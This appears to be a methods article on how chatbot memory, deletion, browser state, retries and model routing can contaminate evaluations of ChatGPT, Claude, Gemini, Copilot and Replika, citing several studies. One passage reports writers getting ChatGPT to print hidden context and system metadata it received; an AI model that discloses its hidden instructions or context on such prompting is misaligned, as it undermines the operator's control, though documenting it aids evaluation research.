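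A ChatGPT user can't switch a temporary chat to "Unpersonalized" after the chat has started. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, even if it started without personalization. Saving chats as a record could therefore add their contents to memory, which an evaluator can avoid by copying the text into a separate file instead.

Claude's temporary chats, called incognito chats, neither use nor add to memory, but Claude can still use the account's personal preferences and custom styles in them, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Some users also can't create files or run code in incognito chats, which makes them a poor choice for testing those features. Anthropic doesn't say there whether Claude can search older chats from an incognito chat, so evaluators on paid plans, which include that search, should turn it off separately.

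By November 23, Anthropic's description of Claude's memory included an option to turn memory off for a single chat, which the August 31 description did not mention. The option also stops Claude from searching past chats from within that chat, and unlike incognito mode, it works inside projects. In August, memory was off by default on Team and Enterprise plans. It now starts on for each member in most organizations created on or after October 31, but in older ones it stays off until the member turns it on. Two universities with the same plan may therefore have different defaults.

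Gemini's rollout also differed by region. In February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that free users were starting to get personalization from past chats everywhere except Europe. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* later described the setting as on by default, but the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists memory among the features for which Google relies on users' consent under EU or UK law. European evaluators should check the setting and record it.

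Google's instructions from March describe a switch for turning off Personal Intelligence, Gemini's broader personalization feature, in a single chat. Turning it off stops Gemini from using past chats, saved instructions and connected apps in that chat, but Gemini can still use the chat to personalize later ones. The feature comes back on with every new chat, so an evaluator who asks each question in a new chat has to turn it off every time. If she forgets, the answer may draw on her earlier questions.

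In temporary chats, Gemini doesn't personalize its responses or save information for later personalization, according to the August 26 version of Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. Custom assistants (Gems) and many connected apps are also unavailable. Most connected apps are also unavailable when a user turns off "Keep Activity", the setting that saves chats to the account. Google explained in July that the setting is on by default for adults and that turning it off removes Google Maps, Flights and YouTube, among others. An evaluator who used either method to isolate travel questions from other chats would also have removed tools that many travelers use.

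### A symptom question after a week of tests

Suppose an evaluator spends a week testing ChatGPT's answers about multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease of the nervous system that can cause numbness. She writes many of the prompts as a patient would: "I was diagnosed two years ago. Should I exercise?" She opens a new chat for each question but leaves memory on. The following Monday, she starts testing answers about symptoms in people with no known illness and asks, "My left hand has been numb since this morning. What could it be?"

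With nothing else in the context, a good answer would consider several causes, such as pressure on a nerve, and explain when sudden numbness could be a sign of a stroke. Information from the previous week could change that answer in several ways.

| What the account contains | How it could affect the answer | What blocks it in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| A saved memory that the user has MS | The answer treats the numbness as a possible relapse | Delete the memory or turn off "Reference saved memories" |
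| Last week's chats | The answer favors MS even if the list of saved memories is empty | Turn off "Reference chat history" |
| A custom instruction to answer in under 100 words | The answer leaves out causes or warning signs | Delete the instruction |
| A spreadsheet of questions and reference answers in Library | The answer follows the wording of the answer key | Delete the file from Library |
| Emails with a neurologist about the study | The answer uses details from the study | Disconnect Gmail |

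Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history", but not the other way around. If she turns off only "Reference chat history", the false diagnosis can still reach the new chat through saved memories. She could also have kept the first test in a project with project-only memory, which would have prevented ordinary chats from using it.

The simplest way to keep out memory from other chats is to use an unpersonalized temporary chat, which also excludes custom instructions and plugins. It should block Library files and connected apps too, since OpenAI lists them among the sources that memory can use. A tester would still need to start a new temporary chat for every question.

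A relevance filter would not have protected her, because a doctor would want to know about the MS diagnosis if it were true. In PersistBench, the median model failed to make full use of a helpful memory in only 16.5% of samples. A model that is good at using memory is therefore likely to use the false diagnosis too.

Memory from other chats could raise or lower her scores. In the first test, the information that the user had MS could have made vague questions easier to answer correctly. In the second, it could have led the model to miss a stroke. If she compared the two tests, she might conclude that ChatGPT answers questions about MS better than questions about general symptoms, when part of the difference came from her account's memory.

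Claude, by contrast, does not save health topics by default, so it shouldn't store the diagnosis. But it does save information about a user's work, and a note that she compares chatbots' answers about MS could have a similar effect to storing the diagnosis. Turning off "Memory" before the first message would block both the note and searches of her old chats. She would still have to remove any personal preferences or styles by hand. In Gemini, a temporary chat would keep the previous week's chats from personalizing the answer.

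Checking afterward whether a reply used memory is harder. ChatGPT may list the sources of personal information below a reply, but both this list and the memory summary can be incomplete. Claude shows when it searches past chats and marks chats without memory with a crossed-out icon, which an evaluator can save in a screenshot. 9to5Google suggests asking Gemini whether it used information from past chats, but the reply would be weak evidence because the model generates it the same way as any other answer.

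A better check is to ask the question several times in both the account used for the MS tests and a new account with the same plan and settings. If MS comes up much more often in the old account, stored information is the likely cause.

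## Whether deleting chats and memories removes their influence

Many evaluators delete the chat after each question instead of preventing the product from storing anything. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested chatbots with 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. After each question, the investigators saved the reply, deleted the exchange from the visible history and opened a new chat. They also disabled memory where they could, and relied on deletion where the product didn't have that option.

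A saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, so OpenAI advises users who want to remove one fully to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. According to Anthropic's description on August 31, 2026, the older version of Claude's memory drops a deleted chat from its summary within 24 hours, while the newer version keeps the memory entries until the user deletes those too.

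### Five products and two invented people

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested deletion in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, using free accounts in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with 83 kinds of personal detail each, such as a blood type, a medical condition and a home address. They chose rare but plausible values, so that a correct answer probably came from the account.

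In some of the accounts' conversations, the details came up naturally while the user asked for help with a task. In the rest, the user pasted in a text that contained the details and words such as "remember", then asked for help with the text.

Jarin and colleagues questioned the products with chats and saved memory both kept, then with only the chats deleted, and then with both deleted. They waited 48 hours before testing the effect of deletion, because providers say it can take time to take effect. In one type of question, they asked directly whether the product remembered a detail and, if so, what it was. In three other types, they tried to draw the detail out indirectly, for instance through a task that required it. They ran everything three times and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each reply gave the correct value.

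### Deleting only the chats

Clearing the chat history made almost no difference to how often the products disclosed the detail. Averaged over the four question types, they disclosed it in about 19% of replies before the deletion and about 20% after. The rate fell from 27.5% to 23.8% for direct questions and rose from an average of 16.5% to 18.9% for indirect ones.

This is expected from the products' own descriptions, because the saved memories were still in the account. An evaluator who clears the history after every question but leaves memory on should therefore expect most of the carry-over from earlier questions to remain.

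### Deleting chats and memories

Full deletion had a much larger effect, but not in every case. The middle columns of the table give disclosure rates for direct questions, first with saved memory kept and then after full deletion.

| Product | Details from ordinary conversation | Details from pasted text | All question types after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% | 17.8% |
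| Replika | about 26% → 13.4% | about 21% → 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% | 2.1% |

The last column gives direct questions half the weight. If all four question types count equally, as in the 19% and 20% above, the five products average about 8.6% after full deletion. Deleting the memories as well as the chats therefore removed more than half of the disclosure.

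"Full deletion" also meant different things in different products. Gemini's option to delete memories was unavailable, so for full deletion the team repeated the procedure it had used to delete the chats. The fall from 10.3% to zero therefore can't have come from a separate memory control. The 48-hour wait may explain it, if the team waited less time before questioning the accounts whose chats it had deleted. Google aims to remove deleted activity from view immediately and then begins erasing it from storage, so an empty history doesn't show that the data is gone.

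Jarin and colleagues don't describe how they deleted anything in Replika. According to Replika's *Can I delete my conversations*, users can't delete their entire message history without deleting the account. If that was already true in the summer, the 15.4% may come from accounts that still had their chats.

Two days may have been too short for ChatGPT to finish deleting the data. When a user turns off chat-history recall, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Jarin and colleagues also report using the "delete all" option for saved memories, which may not have removed everything ChatGPT had derived from the chats. Repeating the questions a month later would have shown whether the remaining disclosure came from delayed deletion.

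### Copies in other chats

Information can also spread from one chat to another before anyone deletes it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they live in Paris. If the user deletes that message and the reply to it, later replies still contain enough to work out the city. To remove a message *m* reliably, Ohrimenko argues, the product must delete the whole set

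Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′₁) ∪ Dep(*m*′₂) ∪ …

where *m*′₁, *m*′₂ and so on are the replies that the model wrote with *m* in its context. The definition applies to itself, so the set also includes replies based on those replies.

Suppose ChatGPT draws on an evaluator's first chat when answering in the fifth, and on the fifth when answering in the ninth. Deleting the first chat leaves the fifth and ninth, both of which it may have influenced. The strict definition covers every reply that could contain information from the first chat, including many that don't, but an evaluator can't see which ones do.

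Asking the chatbot to forget something is even less reliable. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, a fact disappeared from Copilot's saved memories, and Copilot said it would not retain the fact. The fact then came up again because it was still in the chat history.

*MemCut* (2026) measured how much information survives deletion in three experimental memory systems, using 456 facts about users. After the researchers deleted the passage where the user disclosed a fact, the assistants answered fewer questions about it correctly. In a system that stored raw messages, accuracy fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. But across the three systems, 85–99% of the facts could still be recovered from what remained. Only 1.8% of the evidence for a fact was in the same session as the disclosure.

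If an evaluator writes 60 questions as the same diabetic patient and deletes only the chat that names the disease, the model could still infer it from the remaining questions about insulin and blood sugar. This is a good reason not to delete selectively, though it can't explain the results of *FORGETMENOT*, where the team tried to delete everything.

### Lucky guesses

Jarin and colleagues had no comparison accounts that never received the details. Without them, a lucky guess counts as a failed deletion. In simplified form, the disclosure rate *d* is

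*d* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*

where *r* is the share of details that the product can still retrieve and states when asked, and *g* is the chance that it gives the right value without retrieving it. After full deletion, ChatGPT answered 26.7% of direct questions correctly about details from ordinary conversation. If it never guessed right, *r* is also 26.7%. If it guessed right 10% of the time, *r* is about 18.6%.

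The rare values should keep *g* low for a medical condition or a passport number, but the 83 details also include gender, marital status and alcohol use, which have few possible answers. Some questions may also have given hints. The study's list describes a job promotion as a life event "related to a career milestone", and a product asked about a career milestone could easily guess a promotion. Copilot disclosed a promotion after full deletion. ChatGPT disclosed ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease it would be much less likely to guess.

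Jarin and colleagues had a label for replies that gave a specific but wrong value, but they don't report how often such replies occurred after deletion. That rate would have helped show whether correct replies could have been guesses, because a product that gives many made-up wrong answers will also give some right ones by chance.

Full deletion probably did not stop Copilot from using details from ordinary conversation. Its direct-question rate for those details was 23.8% after full deletion, almost the same as the 24.8% with saved memory kept. Copilot is unlikely to have guessed about a quarter of the details without memory, because it should then have done the same in the accounts with pasted text, where the rate fell to 1.9%.

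A failed or slow deletion is more likely, but it may have affected only one or two accounts. Each direct-question figure comes from roughly 500 replies (83 details, two people, three runs). Those replies aren't independent tests of deletion, since one failure would affect every answer from the same account. Two invented people are also too few to estimate how often deletion fails in any of the five products. Copilot's app has changed since the tests, with a new version released on August 18, 2026.

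The questioning may also have caused carry-over between chats. The team deleted the memories but doesn't describe turning memory off afterward. If a product guessed in one chat that the user was vegetarian, it could have saved the guess and repeated it in later chats, so that one lucky guess counted several times.

Automated grading is a smaller concern. GPT-4.1 correctly graded 99% of 500 replies that two people had labeled by hand. A 1% error rate hardly matters for ChatGPT. For Claude, it could explain all the disclosures of details from ordinary conversation (0.6% for direct questions and 0.3% for indirect ones), but not the 5.0% disclosure rate after pasted text.

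Guessing and grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain ChatGPT's result. The ranking of the five products is much less certain because the deletion steps differed and each product had few accounts.

### What the memory page leaves out

An evaluator might check an account by opening its memory page. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats but kept saved memory, then compared the memory page with what the products returned when prompted directly. Their figures cover details from ordinary conversation.

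| Product | Details shown on the memory page | Details disclosed to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Copilot | None | 34.9% |
| Gemini | None | 30.1% |

The gap averaged 21.2 percentage points, some of which may come from the counting method. ChatGPT's 71.1% is about twice its disclosure rate of 35.0%, which suggests that a detail counted if ChatGPT gave it even once. If a product has a one-in-five chance of guessing a detail correctly, it has a 49% chance of doing so at least once in three tries.

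OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary can be incomplete. Replika shows some memories in a tab, but others belong to "a deeper system" that draws on the user's conversation history. An empty memory page is therefore weak evidence that an account has no remaining memories.

### Recall and influence

*FORGETMENOT* measured whether a product could state a detail when asked about it, but an evaluator usually needs to know whether the detail changes answers to other questions. A question about a user's blood type may cause the product to look for that detail, while a question about tax law probably won't. The 17.8% for ChatGPT is therefore not an estimate of how many test answers old chats would affect.

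Stored information can also change an answer when nobody asks about it. The software developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to guess the location of an ambiguous neighborhood photo. He then realized that ChatGPT could infer from previous chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, California, and had to rerun the experiment. Asking only what ChatGPT remembered about photography would not have revealed the problem.

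Comparing answers before and after a deletion tests influence more directly. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* did this with NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from chosen documents. The researchers removed lung disease guidelines dated 2023 or later from its sources, then asked about the "ABE" assessment, which the older guidelines don't contain. NotebookLM still referred to the 2023 change to "ABE" because it was in their earlier dialogue. After they erased that dialogue, NotebookLM suggested that "ABE" might be a typo for the older "ABCD", or made up a meaning for the letter B.

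The deletion worked in that case, though it removed earlier dialogue and not account memory. The invented meaning also shows why a baseline matters, since a system with no stored information about a question may still answer confidently, and will sometimes be right.

### Preventing storage

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by preventing the product from storing anything in the first place. They then don't have to find every copy later or wait for a deletion to take effect. *Comparative performance of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek*, which tested the models on a Chinese ultrasound exam, turned off ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions before collecting data.

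*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) judges a deletion by whether the assistant then behaves as if it had never stored the record. In its example, a user discusses three bikes, later mentions buying a fourth, and then asks the assistant to forget the later exchange. The assistant should now behave as if the user had mentioned only three. A tester who never lets the assistant store the test questions meets this standard without having to prove that a deletion worked.

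*Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, the vascular study, used new accounts but left memory at each product's default setting. Where memory was on by default, later answers could still draw on earlier questions in the test, so using a new account does not remove the need to turn memory off.

Turning memory off and deleting memories are separate steps, and an evaluator whose account already has a history should do both. In the current Copilot, turning off saved memories doesn't delete existing ones, according to Microsoft's *privacy controls*. Another setting lets Copilot use activity in Bing, Edge and MSN, so an evaluator who uses those products with the same Microsoft account should turn that off too.

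*FORGETMENOT* did not test any of these preventive settings, so the case for them rests partly on the companies' descriptions. But prevention requires one setting to work, while deletion requires the evaluator to find every copy and the provider to remove each one. Deletion still makes sense when an evaluator has to reuse an account, for example because it has an expensive subscription, though it's worth checking whether the deletion worked.

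### A check with a planted detail

An evaluator can test a reset by giving the product a harmless invented detail and looking for it afterward. The method comes from research on whether models memorize their training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) inserted a random secret into the training text and compared it with the secrets that the researchers could have inserted but did not. Its measure of memorization is

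exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank

Here |*R*| is the number of possible secrets, and the rank is the inserted secret's position when the model orders them from most to least likely. If the secret comes first among 1,024 possibilities, exposure is 10. If it is in the middle, exposure is 1, which is typical for a secret the model has never seen.

A chat website doesn't show the probabilities needed for the ranking, but evaluators can use the same comparison with separate accounts:

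1. Write a list of 50 unusual names for a pet parrot and draw ten at random.
2. Open ten accounts with the same plan and settings, and mention a different one of the ten names in each during an ordinary chat.
3. In a few more accounts, have the same chat without a name.
4. Apply the reset to all of these accounts. Leave some further accounts with a planted name as they are, to confirm that the product stores the name in the first place.
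5. In new chats, first make a request that the name might influence, such as suggesting a name for a boat. Then ask for the parrot's name.

The order in the last step matters because the direct question mentions the parrot, and the product could remember that.

If three of the ten accounts give their own parrot's name after the reset, chance is unlikely to explain it. With 50 equally likely names, three or more matches would happen by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of the test. Models favor some names over others, so the evaluator should also count how often an account gives a name planted in a different account. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) similarly recommends comparing the combined results from several planted secrets with what random guessing would produce.

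Even if none of the ten accounts produces its name, the reset may still fail up to about 26% of the time (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Testing more accounts would lower that limit, but repeating the question in the same ten would help much less.

The evaluator should report results for the direct and indirect questions separately. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) looks for a planted secret in both the raw records and the summaries, then reports whichever leaks more. Averaging the two would make a reset that fails completely in one place look like a partial success. The check should also use different accounts from the real test, because the planted name would otherwise add to the information stored in the test accounts.

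## What refreshing the page or changing the browser resets

The provider stores chats and saved memories on its servers, so refreshing the page or switching browsers doesn't delete them. These steps change the data stored in the browser, and sometimes which account the next message is sent from.

### What a refresh does

When a tester refreshes a page, the browser discards the running copy, including anything the page's program held only in working memory. It then requests the same address and sends the cookies it has stored for the site. The server uses the cookies to identify the account and returns the page's program, which fetches the account's data and displays it.

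The address of an ongoing chat usually contains an identifier for that conversation. After a refresh, the program fetches the conversation from the server, so the earlier messages reappear and can still affect the next answer. Refreshing was enough to reset the chatbot Mitsuku in the 2020 Meena study, but this works only on sites that start a new conversation each time the page loads. Temporary chats may behave differently because they aren't in the account's history.

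A refresh is more useful when the page itself has a fault. It can clear a stuck reply, an unsent draft or an attachment. Some sites save drafts in the browser, so the tester should still check that the input box is empty.

Refreshing can also change which features the page offers. According to *ChatGPT experiments*, the agency Resoneo's tracker of features that OpenAI is testing, ChatGPT's page loads with a set of feature switches and experiment settings every time. The tracker recently counted about 577 switches. Many may only add a button, so this isn't evidence that refreshing changes the replies. But a tester who refreshes halfway through a session could get a different menu or a new tool, and should check the settings again.

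### Cookies, private windows and profiles

Browsers store a site's information in several places. Cookies are small pieces of text that the browser sends with each request, and they usually include the login. Local storage holds data that the page's program can read on later visits, such as a preferred layout. Both remain after a refresh and can remain after the browser is closed.

The browser cache holds copies of downloaded files, such as images and program code, so that pages load faster. Emptying it doesn't log the user out or remove a chat. Zuo and colleagues disabled the cache in their study of brain injury advice, but this probably did little to keep the questions separate, and opening new chats did far more.

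A private window uses temporary storage, which the browser deletes afterward. In Chrome, private windows open at the same time share cookies, so a tester has to close all of them to start fresh. A new browser profile also starts empty, but it keeps its data until the user deletes it.

In the table, "Yes" means the action resets the item, and "?" means the result depends on how the site works. If an action logs the tester out, the table shows the result after they sign back in to the same account, except in the row for a new account.

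| Action | Open chat | Model choice | Tool switches | Site data | Login | Saved memory | Network address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh | No, if the address names the chat | ? | ? | No | No | No | No |
| New chat | Yes | ? | ? | No | No | No | No |
| Private window | Yes, unless reopened | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clear cookies and site data | Yes, unless reopened | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
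| New browser profile | Yes, unless reopened | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Log out | Yes, unless reopened | ? | ? | ? | Yes | No | No |
| New account in the same browser | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
| New network | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The effect on model choice and tool switches is the least certain, because a site can store them in the page, the browser, the chat or the account. A switch can also return to its default without the tester noticing, as Gemini's Personal Intelligence does in every new chat. It is safest to set and record the model and the switches before each question.

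Only a new account starts without the old memories. An existing account can also contain chats that the tester doesn't see. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which stay in the account but don't appear in the regular history or in search. Someone who takes over a shared account and finds an empty history therefore can't conclude that the account has no past chats.

The browser matters much more for testers who aren't logged in. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of tracking on chatbot websites, explains that signing in shifts tracking from cookies, browser fingerprints and network addresses to details such as the user's email address and name. A tester who isn't logged in can remove the cookies by closing all private windows between questions, but the fingerprint and network address may stay the same. This does little for a signed-in tester, because logging back in identifies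 the account again.

Changing the network between questions removes one of these signals but can also change the country the request seems to come from. For most tests, it is better to use one network throughout, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Wang and colleagues' browser procedure

At the start of each run, Wang and colleagues' software opened a new Chrome profile for each session and paused while a person logged in. The separate profiles kept sessions from sharing cookies, local storage or other site data. Before every prompt, the software opened a new chat and selected the model again. The team also deleted the chat history between experiments and at the start of each run.

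The paper's main text refers to "a fresh browser instance" for each query, but according to the appendix, each browser profile lasted for a whole run so that the account stayed logged in. The appendix's description is more plausible because the study needed about 51,000 replies from the chat websites, and a new profile for each would have required as many manual logins.

Cookies therefore probably carried over from one question to the next within a run. Memory was off and each question was asked in a new chat, so this is unlikely to have had much effect. But a site could still have recognized the session and treated later questions differently.

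The software checked the page twice a second and saved a reply only when two separate signals on the page showed it was complete. If no reply appeared within 90 seconds, the software refreshed the page once. If the reply was still incomplete after 600 seconds, it opened a new chat, selected the model again and resubmitted the prompt.

If the server has finished the reply and only the page is stuck, refreshing displays that reply. Resubmitting the prompt makes the model generate another one, which may be better or worse, so it can change the data.

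### Page faults that change the test

One of the websites turned pasted prompts of several paragraphs into file attachments. This changes the test, because the product may process a file differently from a typed message. It would also affect some benchmarks more than others, since each ARC science question came with 25 worked examples, while the WinoGrande prompts were short. A product could then appear weak at science only because it received the questions as files.

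Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by having the software enter the text without pasting it. The many researchers who paste prompts by hand, as Burns and colleagues did with ChatGPT, should check that each prompt appears as ordinary text in the chat.

Software can also record a cut-off reply, because chat websites display a reply while the model is still writing it. In the deletion study *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin and colleagues had their software read Gemini's reply up to five times, stopping once two readings in a row matched. This catches most unfinished replies, but two readings could also match if the reply paused partway through. Waiting for two separate signs of completion is safer.

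Cutting off a reply matters most when the important part comes last. In a worked arithmetic problem, the last part is usually the answer, and in medical advice it may be the warning about when to call an ambulance. In *FORGETMENOT*, a reply cut off before it disclosed a personal detail would have made the deletion look more successful than it was.

Sometimes the prompt doesn't reach the product. Replika's input box rejected text that the software inserted directly, so the software had to type it one character at a time. It also checked that the new message had appeared on the page before recording the exchange. Without that check, a program working through a long conversation could save the previous reply as the answer to the next question.

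The page can also add text that isn't part of the reply. Some of the pages that Wang and colleagues saved had the label "Claude responded:" before the reply, or repeated the reply's first line. On AITA, the sycophancy benchmark, their scoring program searched the first 150 characters for the verdict. A repeated line could have pushed the verdict past that limit, so the program removed the added text before scoring.

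### Retries, regenerated replies and edited prompts

Most chat websites have a button that generates another reply to the same message. If a tester uses it whenever a reply is wrong, and stops at the first correct one, the score rises even though the product hasn't improved. Suppose each reply to a question is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least one correct reply in *k* tries is

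1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each try independently has a 70% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 91% with two tries and 97.3% with three. Testers can unintentionally cause a milder version of this effect, for example by regenerating replies that look odd.

Retrying only after a technical fault is much safer, and Miao and colleagues followed this rule in their study of bacterial vaginosis. It can still introduce bias if faults are more common with wrong answers. Let *a* be the chance of a fault when the reply would have been correct, and *b* the chance when it would have been wrong. If the tester retries until a reply is complete, the expected score on the question is

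*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

When *a* and *b* are equal, the score is *p*. If *p* is 70%, *a* is 2% and *b* is 10%, the score is 71.8%. *a* and *b* could plausibly differ like this under a time limit, because a model may write for longer when a problem is hard for it.

Refusals need a separate rule because users would also receive them. Wang and colleagues kept refusals and did not retry them, but they excluded replies without a usable answer, including refusals, from the accuracy scores. This has much the same effect as retrying. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, incorrectly 20% and refuses 20%, its expected score is 75% whether the tester excludes the refusals or retries until the model answers. If refusals count as failures, the score is 60%.

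This made little difference to the study as a whole, because 99.9% of replies had a usable answer. But it may have affected one of the two statistically significant results in which the interface scored higher than the API. GPT-5.3 Instant gave a usable answer to 98.0% of the BBQ stereotype questions through the interface and 99.3% through the API. If replies without a usable answer count as wrong, the interface's score falls from 93.9% to about 92.0% and the API's from 91.5% to about 90.9%, which cuts the interface's lead by about half.

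Editing a prompt changes the question, so if a tester adds a sentence to clarify an ambiguous question for one chatbot, the other chatbots should get the new version too, even if they understood the original. Editing can also leave gaps in the record. A chat website may display only the latest version of a message, so a screenshot taken at the end might show neither the original prompt nor the first reply.

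A study should decide before testing which reply counts, such as the first complete one, and which faults justify another attempt. For every attempt, including failed ones, the log should contain:

- the exact prompt and the time the tester sent it
- the displayed model and the tool settings
- the full reply, or as much of it as appeared
- the reason for any refresh, retry, regeneration or edit
- whether this reply counted toward the score

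Wang and colleagues used software that logged timeouts, retries and incomplete replies. It also saved the full page for every completed question and never overwrote it, so another researcher could check the scoring against what the website displayed.

The published results should report the number of retries for each product and how much they could change its score. Suppose a chatbot gets 85 of 100 questions right, including five of the six that needed a retry. Its score would be 80 if all six counted as wrong and 86 if all six counted as right, so a three-point lead over another chatbot would depend on how the study treated retries.

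### Device details in ChatGPT's context

In spring 2025, two writers reported that ChatGPT added details about the user's device and account to the context. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) described asking ChatGPT to print several sections of text it had received along with his message. One section, headed "User Interaction Metadata", had 12 entries. *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (Embrace The Red, 2025), a security blog article, reported a similar list of 17 entries from the ChatGPT website.

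| Detail | Willison, iPhone app | Embrace The Red, website |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | 237 weeks | 63 weeks |
| Local hour | 6 | 17 |
| Average message length | 3957.0 | 176.1 |
| Time since arriving on the page | Not listed | 3457.0 seconds |
| Page dimensions | Not listed | 664x1302 |
| Screen dimensions | Not listed | 900x1440 |
| Pixel ratio | Not listed | About 2.2 |
| Dark mode | Not listed | On |

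Both lists also gave the country, the subscription plan and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser or app. If the lists were accurate, a refresh would probably have restarted the count of seconds and a different browser would have changed the user agent, so either step would have slightly changed the text the model received.

A model asked to print its instructions can make up text. Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT had invented a note about "3 memory-wipe events". One entry in Willison's list recorded him as active on two days "in the last 1 day", which is impossible.

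Still, ChatGPT very probably did receive details of this kind at the time. The two lists agree in ways that would be hard to explain if the model had invented them. Both include the obscure model label "gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116", which was not in Willison's prompt. The website list has five more entries than the iPhone list, and all five are things a web page can measure in a browser. Embrace The Red also checked the findings on two accounts.

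Neither writer tested whether the device details changed any answers. Screen size is unlikely to affect an arithmetic problem, but the country could affect an answer about the law or which emergency number to call. The running statistics are a bigger concern for testing because an evaluator's own tests would change them. The lists included the average message length, the models used in past chats and the topics of recent messages.

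The context also contained much more direct information about earlier tests. Embrace The Red found a section with the user's messages from about 40 recent chats, but not ChatGPT's replies. An evaluator who opened a new chat for every question could still have had the previous 40 or so questions in the context. Willison said his prompt worked only when "Reference chat history" was on, so turning that setting off probably removed these sections.

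These reports don't establish what ChatGPT receives now, because OpenAI has since changed its memory system. An evaluator could check for device details by asking the model for the page dimensions in a new chat, resizing the window, refreshing the page and asking again in another new chat. If the answers match the window through several changes, the product is supplying the information. If they don't, the details could still be in the context, because the model may have instructions not to reveal them. Using the same browser, window size and network for every product takes little effort and removes most of these differences.

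## Routing, updates and other conditions the provider controls

A tester with a new account, an empty browser profile and a new chat still doesn't control which model answers, what hidden instructions the provider adds or which server handles the request. If the provider changes one of these between two tests, the results can differ even though nothing carries over from the first test to the second.

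Wang and colleagues recorded what their study could do about each of the nine layers between a typed question and a displayed reply. The last column lists what could still have affected their results.

| Layer | What the study did | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Sent identical plain text | Very little |
| Account and routing | Kept to one plan per provider and rotated accounts | Hidden routing, experimental groups |
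| User context | Turned off personalization | Very little, if the settings worked |
| Provider's instructions | Tested circulated copies of system prompts | The real prompts |
| Sampling and reasoning | Tested several settings through the API | The settings the app uses |
| Serving stack | Sent API and interface requests at the same time | Batching, caching, separate servers |
| Model weights | Matched the closest documented names | The exact version |
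| Tools | Turned them off, or asked Gemini not to search | Any searches Gemini ran anyway |
| Output processing | Reduced replies to plain text before scoring | Filters that act before the page shows a reply |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tools can't explain the gap between the API and the interface, because they kept tools the same on both. This is convincing for ChatGPT and Claude, where they switched tools off, but for Gemini it depends on whether the model followed a request not to use them.

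### Which model answers

ChatGPT has at times switched automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, depending on how complex a question seemed. TechRadar found automatic switching on by default. In December 2026, according to OpenAI, Plus and Pro users set the thinking level themselves on the website. Business accounts still had a "Higher intelligence" setting, which controlled whether ChatGPT did extra thinking automatically while the menu showed "Instant".

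Suppose the reasoning model answers 90% of questions correctly and the fast model 80%. If the product sends a share *w* of the questions to the reasoning model, the expected score is

0.9*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*)

When *w* rises from 30% to 60%, the score rises from 83% to 86%, although neither model has improved. Changing the wording of questions could raise the score in the same way. For example, an evaluator might add irrelevant details to medical questions to see whether they confuse the model. If the longer versions went to the reasoning model more often, the details would seem to help.

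Testers can select a named model and turn automatic switching off, but an administrator may still control part of the choice. In workspaces with GPT-5.5, OpenAI let administrators redirect reasoning requests from "Auto" to a smaller model, Thinking mini, so two universities could both report testing ChatGPT Enterprise on "Auto" and have tested different models.

Usage limits can also change which model answers. In June 2026, OpenAI allowed Plus and Go users 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which chats switched to a mini version. An evaluator who entered 200 questions in two hours would have got the last 40 answers from the mini model. If the mini model were 10 percentage points less accurate, the overall score would fall by two points, but the score for a topic covered only in those last 40 questions would fall by 10.

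The fallback may also be a model that the tester can't select. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it left GPT-5.4 mini out of the model picker. A paying user who suspected a switch would have had trouble rerunning the earlier questions on that model for comparison. The December help page says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a user reaches a Thinking limit.

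In June, the free plan's limits could vary with the market, system conditions and individual usage. Heavy traffic, a different country or the evaluator's own earlier questions could have triggered the switch sooner. By December, free users had unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, so the switch is less likely to affect a plain text test now.

Providers also introduce changes to some accounts before others. GPT-5.6 Luna was still "becoming the default" for free users in December, so two free accounts opened on the same day might have had different models. A tester may notice a new menu or model name, but probably not an experiment with the hidden instructions. A tester who uses only one account per product can mistake a difference between experimental groups for a difference between products, and asking more questions in the same accounts won't correct this. Wang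 and colleagues rotated their accounts for this reason and found no statistically significant differences between accounts.

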